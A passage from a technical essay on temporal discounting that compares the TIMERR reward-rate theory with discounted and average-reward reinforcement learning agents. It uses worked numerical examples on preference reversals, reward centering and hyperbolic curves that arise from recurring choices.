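The timing of the calculation does not affect the agent's choices. Namboodiri and colleagues describe a version of TIMERR for simple animals such as insects, which calculate the reward rate over T + t when a reward arrives and store the resulting value for later choices. This version makes the same choices as the original. The sliding and leaky agents also measure the reward rate at delivery, so they differ from TIMERR in that their windows do not stretch.

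One of the theory's own extensions separates the two jobs of T completely. Namboodiri and colleagues point out that a very hungry animal might need to discount steeply, while still needing a long record to estimate a reliably. They therefore multiply T in the denominator by a factor s that depends on the animal's state:

S = (r − at)/(1 + t/(sT)).

With T = 100 and s = 0.1, the agent estimates a over 100 units of time but divides as if its window were 10. Its values for the reward of 10 are 4.5 and 1.2, the same as for a stretching agent with a window of 10. The agent can therefore have a hyperbolic-like curve without using a window that may be too short to estimate a well. But letting s vary also weakens the theory. Namboodiri and colleagues call the link between the past window and the steepness of discounting their major falsifiable prediction, and an experimenter who measured an animal's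 past window exactly would still need to know s to predict how steeply it should discount.

### Planning to wait and then not waiting

Suppose a stretching agent with a = 0 can choose between 5 units after a delay of 2 and 8 units after a delay of 8. If both delays grow by D, it prefers the larger reward when

8/(T + 8 + D) > 5/(T + 2 + D),

which simplifies to T + D > 8. The preference switches when the added delay is 8 − T. With a window longer than 8 the agent always prefers the larger reward. With T = 4 it prefers the larger reward only when the added delay is more than 4.

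This agent, with T = 4, makes a plan 10 units of time in advance, when the rewards are 12 and 18 units away, and reconsiders as they approach. The table shows the average reward rate it would assign to each option, first with a window that stays at 4 and then with a memory that also includes the time it has spent waiting.

| Time waited | Window stays at 4: 5 units | Window stays at 4: 8 units | Wait remembered: 5 units | Wait remembered: 8 units |
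|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.313 | 0.364 | 0.313 | 0.364 |
| 6 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.313 | 0.364 |
| 10 | 0.833 | 0.667 | 0.313 | 0.364 |

The agent with the fixed window plans to take 8 units of reward, becomes indifferent after waiting 6 units of time, and ends up taking 5 units of reward, which is a dynamic reversal. It reverses because it forgets the time it has already spent; it had no past rewards to forget, since a = 0. When it made the plan, it averaged the 8 units of reward over 22 units of time, including the 10 it has now waited. When it reconsiders, it averages them over only 12.

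If the agent adds the wait to its remembered past, the reversal disappears. After it has waited s, the remembered past is T + s and the remaining delay is t − s, which still sum to T + t. When a is above zero, the reversal also disappears if the agent remembers its earlier earnings, because it earns nothing during the wait and the reward total stays at aT + r. Each option therefore keeps the average it had in the plan.

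In this example, the agent still prefers the larger reward at delays of 2 and 8 if its remembered past is longer than 8, so it needs to remember only just over 4 of the 10 units it waited. An agent that forgets elapsed time slowly can therefore keep some plans and abandon others, depending on how close the options were to begin with.

An agent that remembers the wait doesn't change its plan just because time passes, but it may do so if it receives an unexpected reward. If it unexpectedly receives x units while it waits, it compares (x + 5)/16 with (x + 8)/22. It switches to the smaller, earlier reward if x is more than 3, because the extra units raise its estimate of how much reward it can earn per unit of time.

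### Why a growing memory keeps its plans

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, prove a general condition for time consistency in agents that multiply each future reward by a weight, which can depend on the agent's age and the reward's date. An agent is time-consistent exactly when, at any given age, its weights for all dates still ahead are its initial weights for those dates multiplied by a single constant. Multiplying by a constant scales all the options equally, so it doesn't change how the agent ranks them.

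With a = 0, both versions of the stretching agent fit this description. At age s, the agent with a fixed window gives a reward due on date t the weight T/(T + t − s). For T = 4, the weight on date 12 is 1.375 times the weight on date 18 at age 0, and twice the weight on date 18 at age 10. The agent that remembers its wait uses the weight (T + s)/(T + t). By age s, the weights on both dates have grown by the same factor, (T + s)/T, so their ratio stays at 1.375.

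The same distinction applies to windows that face forwards. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that cares only about its next two steps. It can stop at any time and collect a reward that grows the longer it waits, from 1/2 to 2/3, then 3/4 and so on. At every step it plans to stop at the next one, where the reward is larger. When it gets there, its horizon has moved, so it postpones again and never collects anything. An agent that ignores everything after a fixed date does not have this problem, because its horizon doesn't move. A past window also causes no inconsistency if its starting point is fixed.

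The remembering agent still has a hyperbolic discount curve at every age. With a = 0, the curve at age s is 1/(1 + t/(T + s)), where t is now the remaining delay, so a reward loses half its value at a delay of T + s, the length of the remembered past. That delay is 4 when the agent makes its plan and 14 after it has waited 10. In Halevy's terms, neither agent has stationary preferences. The remembering agent's preferences are time-consistent but not time-invariant, and the fixed-window agent's are the reverse.

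Designers of artificial agents have studied weights of nearly this form. In *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, Hutter (2006) considers an agent that weights a reward on date t by a power of t, such as 1/t². The agent keeps its plans as time passes, and its effective horizon grows in proportion to its age. Hutter finds this growth plausible for people too, since someone aged k seldom plans more than about k years ahead. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also ties each weight to the date of the reward. These agents need weights that fall faster than 1/t, because the sum of 1/t over an endless future is infinite. TIMERR avoids this problem by comparing single rewards, but an agent that added up a long stream of rewards would face it.

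A memory that only grows makes the agent more and more patient, so it cannot explain steep discounting that lasts. An agent could avoid this problem by remembering each wait until the reward arrives and then cutting its memory back to T. It would discount steeply in every new choice and still keep every plan. An experimenter could identify such an agent by offering 5 units of reward after a delay of 2 and 8 units after a delay of 8, either without warning or 10 units of time in advance. With T = 4 and a = 0, it would take the smaller reward in the first case and wait for the larger one in the second. An agent whose window always stays at 4 would take the smaller reward both times.

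### Forgetting that the plan allows for

An agent can forget past rewards and still keep to its plans. The leaky agent forgets continuously, but it judges each option by what its average will be at delivery, so its plan accounts for the forgetting. Suppose it has T = 4 and a current average of a = 2, and faces the same two rewards. At delays of 2 and 8 it values them at 1.85 and 1.08, and takes the smaller. At delays of 12 and 18 it values them at −2.60 and 0.09, and prefers the larger, which is a static reversal. But if it plans for the larger reward and then waits 10 units without earning anything, its average fades from 2 to 0.16. It then values the rewards at 4.74 and 7.43, and keeps to its plan.

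By contrast, the stretching agent with a fixed window counts the whole coming wait when it plans, but later drops that wait from its record. This mismatch causes its dynamic reversals.

Forgetting past rewards can also have the opposite effect, shifting an agent toward the larger reward. A subtracting agent prefers the 8 units if it would earn less than 3 elsewhere during the extra 6 units of waiting, so a must be below 0.5. If a is 0.6 when the agent makes its plan, it plans to take the 5 units. If it keeps updating a while it waits without reward, a may fall below 0.5, and the agent then switches to the larger reward. Both effects occur in a stretching agent with a fixed window. Losing track of elapsed time makes the smaller reward more attractive, and losing old rewards from the window lowers the agent's estimate of what it gives up by waiting.

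Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, looked for dynamic reversals in a program that knew its environment and planned up to ten steps ahead. At each step, the program could take 4 units immediately or advance along a path that gave a reward of 1,000 units after six steps in a row. It discounted rewards hyperbolically, measuring every delay from the current step. When the steepness was 1.8 per step, the program always planned to take the 4 units once and then start along the path, but at the next step it took the 4 units again. Over 200 steps it collected 792 units, when it could have collected 33,000.

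The behaviour is a clear case of procrastination, but it does not follow from Lamont and colleagues' formula. With a steepness of 1.8, the 1,000 units are worth about 85 when they are six steps away. Taking the 4 units first and then starting along the path is worth about 78, so the program should have started at once. They also report that the program was short-sighted at lower steepness and far-sighted at higher steepness, the reverse of what the formula implies. The experiment illustrates a dynamic reversal in a planning program, but it is poor evidence about when one will occur.

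Lattimore and Hutter note that an agent that can foresee its own forgetting may gain by giving up some reward to commit itself in advance. The stretching agent with a window of 4 values the 8 units at 1.45 when they are 18 away, and the 5 units at 1.25 when they are 12 away, so it would give up as much as 1.125 of the 8 units to make its later choice binding. An otherwise identical agent that remembered its wait would give up nothing, because it expects to carry out the plan anyway.

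## Reward-rate estimates inside an agent with a fixed discount factor

An agent that maximises a discounted return has no past window in its objective, because the return adds up only future rewards. But the agent has to learn from past rewards what to expect, so its past can still affect how it values a delay. Whether this could produce a hyperbolic-like curve depends on where the agent uses past rewards in its calculation.

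### The value of a one-off delayed reward

Suppose the agent can take a reward S now or wait t steps for a reward r, earning nothing in the meantime. The offer will not come again. Afterwards the agent returns to its usual activities, from which it expects a discounted return of V, its continuation value. If it takes the immediate reward, its total is S + V. If it waits, both the reward and the return to its usual activities come t steps later, so the total is γ^t(r + V). The two are equal if

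S = γ^t r − (1 − γ^t)V.

The agent therefore discounts the reward exponentially, then subtracts what it loses by resuming its usual activities late. With γ = 0.99, r = 10 and V = 10, the delayed reward is worth 8.1 at a delay of 10 and 3.4 at a delay of 40. If V were zero, these values would be 9.0 and 6.7.

The proportional rate of decline is

−ln γ × (1 + V/S).

This apparent discount rate rises with delay whenever V is positive, because S falls as the delay grows. In the example, the rate is 2.0% per step at a delay of zero, 2.2% at 10 and 4.0% at 40, and the reward becomes worthless at a delay of 69. Under hyperbolic-like discounting, the rate would instead fall with delay.

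The formula resembles the one in TIMERR. It can take the form

S = (r + V)γ^t − V,

while TIMERR gives (r + aT)/(1 + t/T) − aT. An agent that earns a per step has a V of about a/(1 − γ), so V corresponds to aT, with 1/(1 − γ) in place of the window. At a = 0.1, an agent with γ = 0.99 values the reward of 10 at 8.1 and 3.4 at the two delays, and a TIMERR agent with T = 100 values it at 8.2 and 4.3. The difference appears when both horizons shrink. A TIMERR agent with T = 10 has a hyperbolic-like curve over these delays, but no value of γ gives the discounting agent one, because subtracting a positive constant from an exponential always makes the proportional decline speed up.

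The next table keeps a = 0.1 and r = 10, and sets V = a/(1 − γ).

| γ | V | Value at delay 10 | Value at delay 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.84 | −0.84 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 8.09 | 3.38 |
| 0.999 | 100 | 8.90 | 5.68 |
| Approaching 1 | Grows without limit | 9 | 6 |

As γ approaches 1, (1 − γ^t)/(1 − γ) approaches t, so the value approaches r − at. TIMERR gives the same straight line when its window is unlimited.

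Two changes to the assumptions alter the shape of the curve. If the agent can continue its usual activities while it waits, V cancels out and the reward is worth γ^t r, an exact exponential. If V is negative, because the agent expects to lose reward once it is free, the curve becomes hyperbolic-like. With V = −5, the reward of 10 is worth 5 + 5γ^t, which flattens towards 5. But this agent values delay because it postpones a losing activity, which requires no past window.

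A rising discount rate doesn't make the agent reverse its preferences either. Suppose it can choose between 5 units after a delay of 2 and 8 units after a delay of 8. It compares γ²(5 + V) with γ⁸(8 + V). Adding the same delay to both options multiplies both values by the same factor, so their ranking doesn't change. With γ = 0.99, the agent takes the larger reward at every added delay if V is below 43, and the smaller one if V is above 43. It changes its plan during a wait only if its estimate of V crosses 43.

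### A running average of past reward

The clearest case of a past window in a discounting agent comes from Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*. Their method is for continuing tasks, which never end or restart. The agent keeps an estimate R̄ of its average reward and updates it after each new reward R:

R̄ ← R̄ + β(R − R̄).

The step size β is between 0 and 1. A reward received n steps ago has a weight of β(1 − β)^n in the average R̄, so with β = 0.01, a reward from 100 steps ago has about 37% of the weight of the latest one. The average covers roughly the last 1/β steps, and older rewards fade from it gradually, as they do for the leaky agent in the previous section. The agent subtracts R̄ from each reward before learning from it.

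The purpose is to make values easier to learn. As the mathematician David Blackwell showed in 1962, the discounted value of a state is the sum of

average reward/(1 − γ)

and a relative part that differs between states, plus an error that vanishes as γ approaches 1. In Rawat's example of the bus manager, the best policy earns an average of 0.5 per period. With γ = 0.9 the shared part is therefore 5, and the two states, worth 5.34 and 4.31, lie 0.34 above it and 0.69 below it. With γ = 0.99 the shared part grows to 50, but the relative parts hardly change, at 0.33 and −0.67. The manager's choices depend only on the relative parts. A neural network that has to learn a value near 50 for every state can easily make errors larger than the difference of about 1 that matters.

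Although R̄ is an average over a past window, it has no effect on choices once the agent's values have adjusted to it. For the agent with γ = 0.99 and V = 10, centering with R̄ = 0.1 reduces the continuation value to zero, since 0.1/(1 − γ) is 10. It also subtracts 0.1 for each step of waiting, a discounted total of 3.31 over 40 steps. The reward of 10 is then worth 6.69 − 3.31, or 3.38, as before. If R̄ were wrongly 0.05, centering would subtract only 1.655 for the wait, but the centered continuation value would be 5, and postponing it by 40 steps would reduce the total by another 1.655. The result would still be 3.38. Naik and colleagues note more generally that an error of k in the average shifts every centered value by the same amount, k/(1 − γ).

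A change in the average can temporarily affect how an agent values a reward. Suppose a run of good luck raises R̄ to 0.15 before the centered values have adjusted. An agent that plans through the wait, subtracting R̄ at each step, would then value the reward at only 1.72. A Q-learning agent instead chooses by comparing stored estimates of the return from each action. A jump in R̄ doesn't change those estimates until the agent learns from further experience, so its next choice stays the same.

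A plain running average also has a weakness when an agent learns about one policy while following another, because it measures the reward earned by the policy the agent follows. In one of Naik and colleagues' tests, the policy under evaluation earned 0.25 per step, but the running average settled near 0.5, which is about what the agent's actual behaviour earned. They therefore recommend updating R̄ with the temporal-difference error, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the predicted value. When the agent stores its values in a table, this makes R̄ proportional to the sum of the table if both start at zero. The estimate then has no memory length of its own, so 1/β no longer describes how far back it reaches.

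### What reward centering does in experiments

The main experiment in *Reward Centering* used a queue of jobs with rewards of 1, 2, 4 or 8. At each step, a Q-learning agent accepted or rejected the job at the front. Accepting a job with a reward of 1 can leave no server free for one with a reward of 8, so the agent had to learn how much reward it gave up by keeping a server busy. Without centering, the agent learned less well as γ approached 1. With centering, it did at least as well as the ordinary agent at every γ tested, and its learning did not deteriorate near 1. At γ = 0.999, the learned values were around 1,434 without centering and 0.51 with it. Adding a constant between −8 and 8 to every reward changed how well the ordinary agent learned but made little difference to the centered one.

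Naik and colleagues found similar patterns in tasks such as moving a puck, balancing a pendulum and catching falling fruit. All of these experiments measured how much reward the agents collected, and none tested whether centering changes how an agent chooses between a small reward soon and a larger one later. The cancellation described above suggests that it should not once learning has settled.

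Later work supports the gain in learning but qualifies the claim about large discount factors. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) added centering to four standard algorithms on 15 simulated robot tasks. The algorithms improved by an average of 9% to 158%, measured relative to how far each had exceeded random behaviour without centering. The 158% is misleading because one swimming task improved by 2,273% and the other 14 by an average of 7%. Centering removed the harm from adding a constant to all rewards. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 still reduced performance in many tasks, but by much less than without centering. Estimating the reward rate with a plain running average also helped, even for algorithms that learn about one policy while following another, but less than estimating it from the temporal-difference error.

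If a designer sets γ near 1 so that a deep reinforcement learning agent values delays at close to r − at, the agent may therefore learn worse, even with centering.

### Subtracting a constant when episodes end

In a continuing task, subtracting a constant c from every reward lowers the discounted value of every policy by c/(1 − γ) and its average reward by c. The ranking of policies stays the same. If episodes end, an episode of n steps loses

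c(1 − γ^n)/(1 − γ),

or cn when γ = 1, so longer episodes lose more.

Suppose an agent with γ = 1 can finish an episode in 2 steps with a total reward of 3, or in 10 steps with a total of 5. It prefers the longer episode. If a designer subtracts 0.5 from the reward at every step, the totals become 2 and 0, and the agent prefers the shorter one. Subtracting a negative average raises the reward at every step, which favors longer episodes. Naik and colleagues describe an agent that loses 1 unit at every step until it reaches a goal. Subtracting the average of −1 makes every reward zero, so the agent no longer has a reason to reach the goal.

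An agent that receives c less at each step treats a delayed reward as though it had a continuation value of c/(1 − γ), even if nothing follows the episode. An observer could mistake this for a steep time preference. However, the discount rate would again rise with delay.

The shift towards short episodes is a mistake only if the agent has nothing to gain after the episode. If a new episode starts at once, the shorter one is better, because repeating the 2-step episode earns 1.5 units per step and repeating the 10-step episode earns 0.5. Wan and colleagues observed a related effect in a simulated humanoid robot that received reward for moving forward and returned to its starting position when it was about to fall. They trained one version to count only rewards before the restart and another to count rewards both before and after it, with a penalty of 10 for each restart. With one of the algorithms,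 the version that ignored later rewards restarted about once in 10,000 steps and earned 6.2 per step, while the version that counted them restarted about 164 times in 10,000 steps and earned 8.0 per step.

### Average-reward algorithms

Reward centering keeps γ and uses average reward only to help learning, while average-reward algorithms remove γ. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026), Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, argue that γ should not be part of the problem definition and that average reward should be the default objective.

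R-learning, which Schwartz published in 1993, is the basic method of this kind. Shtossel, Shaham and colleagues (2026), in *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs*, set out its two updates. After an action brings a reward r, the agent moves its estimate for that action towards

r − ρ + the value of the best next action,

where ρ is its current estimate of average reward per step. It then updates ρ as well, but only if it took the action because it seemed best, and not to explore.

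In this algorithm, ρ plays the same role as TIMERR's reward-rate estimate a. An agent that waits t steps for a reward r gives up ρ at each step, so it values the reward at r − ρt, as the subtracting agent in the previous section does. SMART, a version for actions of different lengths, makes the same subtraction in a single update, with the action's duration in place of t. It estimates ρ by dividing total reward by total time so far, as TIMERR does with complete memory. Relaxed-SMART instead divides a running average of reward by a running average of duration, both of which gradually give older experience less weight.

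These algorithms estimate a reward rate from the past and use it to decide whether a delay is worthwhile, but they don't discount hyperbolically. With an estimated reward rate ρ of 0.1 and a reward r of 10, the proportional rate at which the reward's value declines rises from 1.0% per step at a delay of zero to 1.7% at a delay of 40, whereas under hyperbolic discounting it would fall. Shortening the memory changes how ρ varies, but value still declines in a straight line as the delay grows. Unlike TIMERR, these algorithms don't divide by the sum of the window and the wait.

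The kind of average can matter when rewards and durations vary together. Shtossel and colleagues argue that dividing average reward by average duration gives the wrong rate in such cases, and propose a modified harmonic mean of the separate rates. In their simulations, using this mean identified the better of two actions more often when rewards and durations kept growing. But it is the wrong measure of opportunity cost. An agent that earns 10 units in 10 steps and then 1 unit in another 10 averages 0.55 units per step (11 units in 20 steps), while the harmonic mean of its two rates, 1 and 0.1, is 0.18. If it used 0.18 as its opportunity cost, it would accept waits that lower its long-run reward.

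Average-reward algorithms are also harder to run reliably. The average may not be well defined if a task can trap an agent in different parts of its environment. *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (2026) notes that the average-reward version of the Bellman update lacks the property that makes repeated discounted updates converge. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors*, Rojas and Lee (2026) found that when agents with neural networks played the video game Breakout, updating the average with the usual temporal-difference error could make the estimate diverge. The estimate stayed stable when they instead used the amount by which the network's predictions changed after each update. An agent's estimate of its reward rate can therefore be far from any average of the rewards it has received.

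### Recent luck and the estimate of V

A short window could still affect a discounting agent that uses it to estimate V. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 at each step. An agent with γ = 0.99 estimates the average reward per step, a, from the last 10 steps and sets V = a/(1 − γ). The correct V is 10. The table shows how the agent would value a one-off reward of 10 after receiving different numbers of rewards in those 10 steps.

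| Rewards in the last 10 steps | Probability | Estimated V | Value at delay 10 | Value at delay 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 0 | 9.04 | 6.69 |
| 1 | 39% | 10 | 8.09 | 3.38 |
| 2 | 19% | 20 | 7.13 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 6% | 30 | 6.18 | −3.24 |

After an empty stretch, the agent would wait 40 steps for the reward rather than take 6 units at once, but after two lucky steps it would accept almost any immediate payment. With a window of 1,000 steps, its estimate of V would usually lie between 9 and 11, so its patience would fluctuate much less.

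Averaging over these fluctuations does not produce a hyperbola. The value of the delayed reward is linear in V, so its average over all possible windows equals its value at the average V, which is 10. The average curve therefore matches that of an agent that knows V exactly, passing through 8.09 and 3.38. Using the sum at which the agent chooses each option half the time gives the same curve, because the median estimate of V is also 10.

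Averaging can distort the curve if an experimenter records refused offers as zero. At delays beyond 69 steps, the offer has a positive value only when the window is empty, so the averaged curve declines by 1% per step, more slowly than at short delays. The curve flattens because the average combines the agent's patient and impatient states. At delays up to 40 steps, the discount rate still rises with delay.

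### Memory, context and reward scaling

An agent can estimate how rich its environment is without explicitly averaging past rewards. A recurrent neural network carries an internal state from one step to the next, and that state can come to depend on recent rewards if training covers both rich and poor environments. A language model can do something similar with its context window, the recent text it takes as input.

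Suppose half the environments give a reward of 1 with probability 0.2 per step, and the rest do so with probability 0.05. With γ = 0.99, the continuation value V is 20 in the richer environments and 5 in the others. After 10 steps without reward, an agent that has learned this distribution would put the probability of being in a richer environment at 15% and its expected V at 7.3. After two rewards in 10 steps, it would estimate 80% and 17.0. Net of the rewards it expects to forgo while waiting, it would value a reward of 10 at a delay of 40 steps at 4.3 after no rewards and 1.1 after two. For an agent that relied only on the 10-step average, these values would be further apart, at 6.7 and 0.1.

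A trained memory can therefore make an agent less patient after a run of good luck, much as a high reward-rate estimate a does in TIMERR. Some foraging agents with recurrent memory adapt to how rich their environment is. But as long as γ governs the agent's choices, what the agent infers about its environment changes V, not γ^t. Averaging over uncertainty about the environment again gives the same value as using the expected V.

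A longer context window gives an agent more of its past to use, which may help it carry out a long plan, but it does not change the weight of a reward 40 steps ahead in its objective. Lengthening the context is therefore different from reducing discounting, although Tannira and Bettencourt describe longer context windows as improving AI agents by reducing discounting.

Designers also use past rewards to set the scale of new ones. Naik and colleagues note that stable_baselines3, a popular library, divides rewards by a running estimate of how much discounted returns vary. A constant scale shrinks r and V equally, so the fraction S/r does not change. If the scale suddenly doubles, a new reward of 10 counts as 5 against a stored V of 10. At a delay of 40, that reward is then worth almost nothing to the agent until the stored values adjust.

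Clipping, which limits rewards to a fixed range, has a more lasting effect. Wan and colleagues explain that existing methods for Atari games often replace each reward with its sign. Rewards of 1 and 10 both become 1, so an agent with a positive V will always take the earlier one. To an observer who knew the original sizes, the agent would look extremely impatient, even though γ had not changed.

### How 1/(1 − γ) differs from a past window

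In an artificial agent, 1/(1 − γ) resembles T, but applies to future rewards rather than past ones. *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs* (2025) explains that multiplying a discounted return by 1 − γ turns it into a weighted average of future rewards. A reward n steps after the next one has a weight of (1 − γ)γ^n. In the running average R̄, a reward n steps before the latest one has a weight of β(1 − β)^n. If β = 1 − γ, the two weights are equal for every n.

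However, T covers rewards the agent has already received, which its choices cannot change, while 1/(1 − γ) covers rewards that depend on what it does next. Neither length determines the other. An agent with β = 0.1 and γ = 0.999 has a memory of about 10 steps and a planning horizon of about 1,000. Once its values have settled, changing β does not affect its choices. Lowering γ from 0.999 to 0.99 reduces the value of the reward in the earlier table, at a delay of 40, from 5.68 to 3.38.

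A designer normally chooses γ before training and keeps it fixed, whereas under TIMERR, T is expected to adapt to how quickly the environment changes and how long its delays are. This difference could narrow. According to *EVAL* (2025), classical methods for maximising average reward solve a series of discounted problems with γ rising towards 1. Naik and colleagues suggest that agents could adjust γ during their lifetimes, using a low value when much is uncertain and a higher one when the world is predictable. Centering would make this easier because the agent could recalculate the shared part of its values at once. For the bus manager, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 would change the shared part from 5 to 50.

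An agent whose γ changes could abandon its plan even if its discount curve is never hyperbolic. Suppose V is zero and the agent can have 5 units after a delay of 12 steps or 8 units after a delay of 18. With γ = 0.9, the 8 units are equivalent to 4.3 units arriving at step 12, so the agent plans to take the 5. If γ rises to 0.99 during the wait, the 8 units are equivalent to 7.5, and the agent switches to the larger reward.

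The most important difference is that TIMERR values one choice at a time and so uses the past to estimate what the agent could earn elsewhere, whereas a discounted return already includes those later earnings through V. If a designer subtracted a separate opportunity cost of a·t from the discounted value, the agent would count the same loss twice. With γ = 0.99, V = 10 and a = 0.1, the value of accepting the reward of 10 at a delay of 40 would fall from 3.4 to −0.6, and the agent would refuse an offer that increases its return. Reward centering avoids this error because it also lowers the continuation value, which reduces the loss from postponing that value by the same amount that it subtracts for waiting.

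A designer could also divide the agent's value by 1 + t/T. With T = 10, the reward would be worth 4.0 at a delay of 10 and 0.7 at a delay of 40, and its proportional rate of decline would fall from 12% per step at a delay of zero to 6% at 40. The curve would be hyperbolic-like over these delays only because the designer had added the denominator, and the agent would no longer maximise its discounted return.

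## Repeated choices as a source of hyperbolic curves without a past window

An agent with a fixed discount factor can show a hyperbolic-like discount curve if it meets the same option repeatedly. When an offer is made only once, the agent's continuation value V does not depend on the delay, and its discount rate rises with delay. If the offer recurs, the agent collects the reward less often when each wait is longer, so V falls as the delay grows. The fall in V bends the exponential curve towards a hyperbola, even if the agent keeps no estimate of its past reward rate.

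### An option that keeps coming back

Suppose an agent waits t steps for a reward r, spends an outside time of τ steps earning nothing, and then meets the same option again, without end. Let W be its discounted return from the moment it meets the option. It will be in the same position t + τ steps later, so

W = γ^t r + γ^(t+τ) W,

which gives W = γ^t r/(1 − γ^(t+τ)). If each encounter instead paid an immediate reward S, encounters would come τ steps apart and the return would be S/(1 − γ^τ). Setting the two returns equal and dividing by r gives the apparent discounting function:

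S/r = γ^t (1 − γ^τ)/(1 − γ^(t+τ)).

As γ approaches 1, γ^t also approaches 1, and 1 − γ^n becomes proportional to n. The function therefore approaches τ/(t + τ), or

1/(1 + t/τ),

which is the standard hyperbola with k = 1/τ. An average-reward agent gives exactly this hyperbola if it learns each delay separately. It values the reward at r − ρt, a straight line when its average reward ρ is fixed, but here ρ is r/(t + τ) and falls as the delay grows.

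The table compares recurring rewards, all with τ = 10, with an isolated reward that nothing follows.

| Case | S/r at delay 10 | S/r at delay 40 | Rate of decline at delay 0 | At delay 10 | At delay 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated, γ = 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Recurring, γ = 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 16.2% | 12.0% | 10.6% |
| Recurring, γ = 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 10.5% | 5.5% | 2.5% |
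| Recurring, γ = 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 10.1% | 5.1% | 2.1% |
| Hyperbola, k = 1/10 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 2.0% |

With γ = 0.99, a reward 10 steps away is worth 0.90 if the choice is made once and 0.47 if it repeats, which is close to the hyperbola's 0.50. A hyperbola fitted to this agent's choices would match them well, even though the agent's objective discounts by only 1% per step.

The proportional rate of decline for a recurring reward is

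−ln γ/(1 − γ^(t+τ)).

This rate always falls with delay, so the curve is hyperbolic-like for every γ below 1, but it never falls below −ln γ, the rate for an isolated reward. With γ = 0.9 that minimum is 10.5%, and the rate has almost reached it by a delay of 40, after which the curve is close to exponential.

The outside time, τ, matters in the same way. An agent with γ = 0.99 has a horizon, 1/(1 − γ), of 100 steps. If τ is also 100, the values at delays of 10 and 40 are 0.86 and 0.56, and the rate of decline falls only from 1.6% to 1.3%. If τ is 1,000, the next encounter is so far off that the agent discounts the reward almost as if it were isolated. The curve is close to a hyperbola only when the cycle, t + τ, is short compared with the agent's horizon.

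The one-off formula, γ^t r − (1 − γ^t)V, gives the same values if V is the return that the agent expects at each delay. With r = 10, γ = 0.99 and τ = 10, V is 44.9 when the recurring delay is 10 and 15.3 when it is 40. The formula then gives 4.7 and 1.6, as in the table. But if an agent that is used to the 10-step delay received a single unexpected offer with a 40-step delay, V would still be 44.9, so the offer would be worth −8.2 and the agent should refuse it.

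Biologists arrived at the hyperbolic limit without a discount factor. In a review, Namboodiri and colleagues trace the idea to optimal foraging theory, which holds that animals maximise their long-run energy intake per unit of time. The theory grew out of a 1966 paper by MacArthur and Pianka. To apply it to a choice between delayed rewards, foraging theorists assumed that the current trial would repeat forever. The animal should then choose the option with the largest r/(τ + t), where τ is the interval between trials. This rule reduces to choosing the largest r/t when τ is zero. Namboodiri and colleagues write that this happens when τ is infinite, but the animal would then take the larger reward.

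A recurring reward produces a hyperbolic discount curve even if it always arrives. Many economists instead explain discounting by risk, since a delayed reward may never arrive. *Microfoundations of Discounting* (2019) also derives discounting from rates of gain, without assuming risk or any bias in the person who chooses.

### Reward inside and outside a pursuit

Sutlief and colleagues extend the foraging argument to agents that also earn reward elsewhere. They call any activity that takes time and may bring reward a pursuit, and divide the agent's world into one pursuit and everything outside it. The outside can include waiting and any number of other pursuits. For each encounter with the pursuit, the agent spends an average time τ outside it and earns reward there at an average rate u. If it always accepts the pursuit, its overall reward rate is

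g = (r + uτ)/(t + τ).

The pursuit is worth r − gt to an agent that maximises its overall rate, because the time it takes would bring gt on average. However, g itself depends on r and t. Substituting the expression for g gives a formula in which each term can vary separately:

S = (r − ut)/(1 + t/τ).

The total cost of the wait, gt, is the sum of the opportunity cost, ut, and the apportionment cost, (g − u)t.

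In one of their examples, a pursuit yields 4 units of reward after a delay of 4, and the agent earns 0.7 units in an outside time of 3. The overall rate is 4.7/7, or 0.67. Over the delay, that rate amounts to 2.7 units, so the pursuit is worth 1.3. Of the 2.7, 0.9 is opportunity cost and 1.8 is apportionment cost. If the agent earned 3 units outside, the pursuit and the outside time would both yield 1 unit per unit of time. The opportunity cost would be 4, the apportionment cost would be zero, and the pursuit would be worth nothing. With 6 units outside, the opportunity cost would be 8, the apportionment cost −2.3, and the pursuit's value −1.7.

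An apportionment cost that can become a gain is hard to picture, and in the published reviews of Sutlief and colleagues' paper, one reviewer still found it unintuitive after revision. The reviewer suggested concentrating on the scaling factor, τ/(t + τ), which is easier to interpret because it is the share of each cycle that the agent spends outside the pursuit. A longer delay reduces this share, and the value of the pursuit net of opportunity cost shrinks in proportion.

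The formula also gives a meaning to the two constants in the standard hyperbola, 1/(1 + kt). The psychologist James Mazur added the 1 in 1987, which kept the value finite at zero delay, and used k to fit differences between individuals. For a reward-rate maximiser, k is 1/τ, and the 1 is the outside time divided by itself. An experimenter who knows the outside time can therefore predict k before observing any choices, but only if the agent earns nothing during that time. Otherwise the fitted k will be too high, because the standard hyperbola has no term for the opportunity cost.

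With r = 10, τ = 10 and u = 0.1, a reward-rate maximiser assigns values of 4.5 at a delay of 10 and 1.2 at a delay of 40, the same as the earlier TIMERR agent with T = 10 and a = 0.1. In the same world, an agent that maximises a discounted return with γ = 0.99 assigns 4.2 and 0.8. Its choices would be hard to distinguish from a TIMERR agent's, although nothing in its objective refers to the past.

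As in TIMERR, the opportunity cost disappears if the agent continues to earn its usual income while it waits. Sutlief and colleagues suggest that this is why people often appear more patient than animals. But in many experiments, people answer questions about a single payment. If the offer will never come again, τ is infinite and the formula predicts no discounting. Repeated choice is a better explanation of discounting in a pigeon that completes hundreds of identical trials than in a person who answers a questionnaire.

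### How outside reward changes a choice

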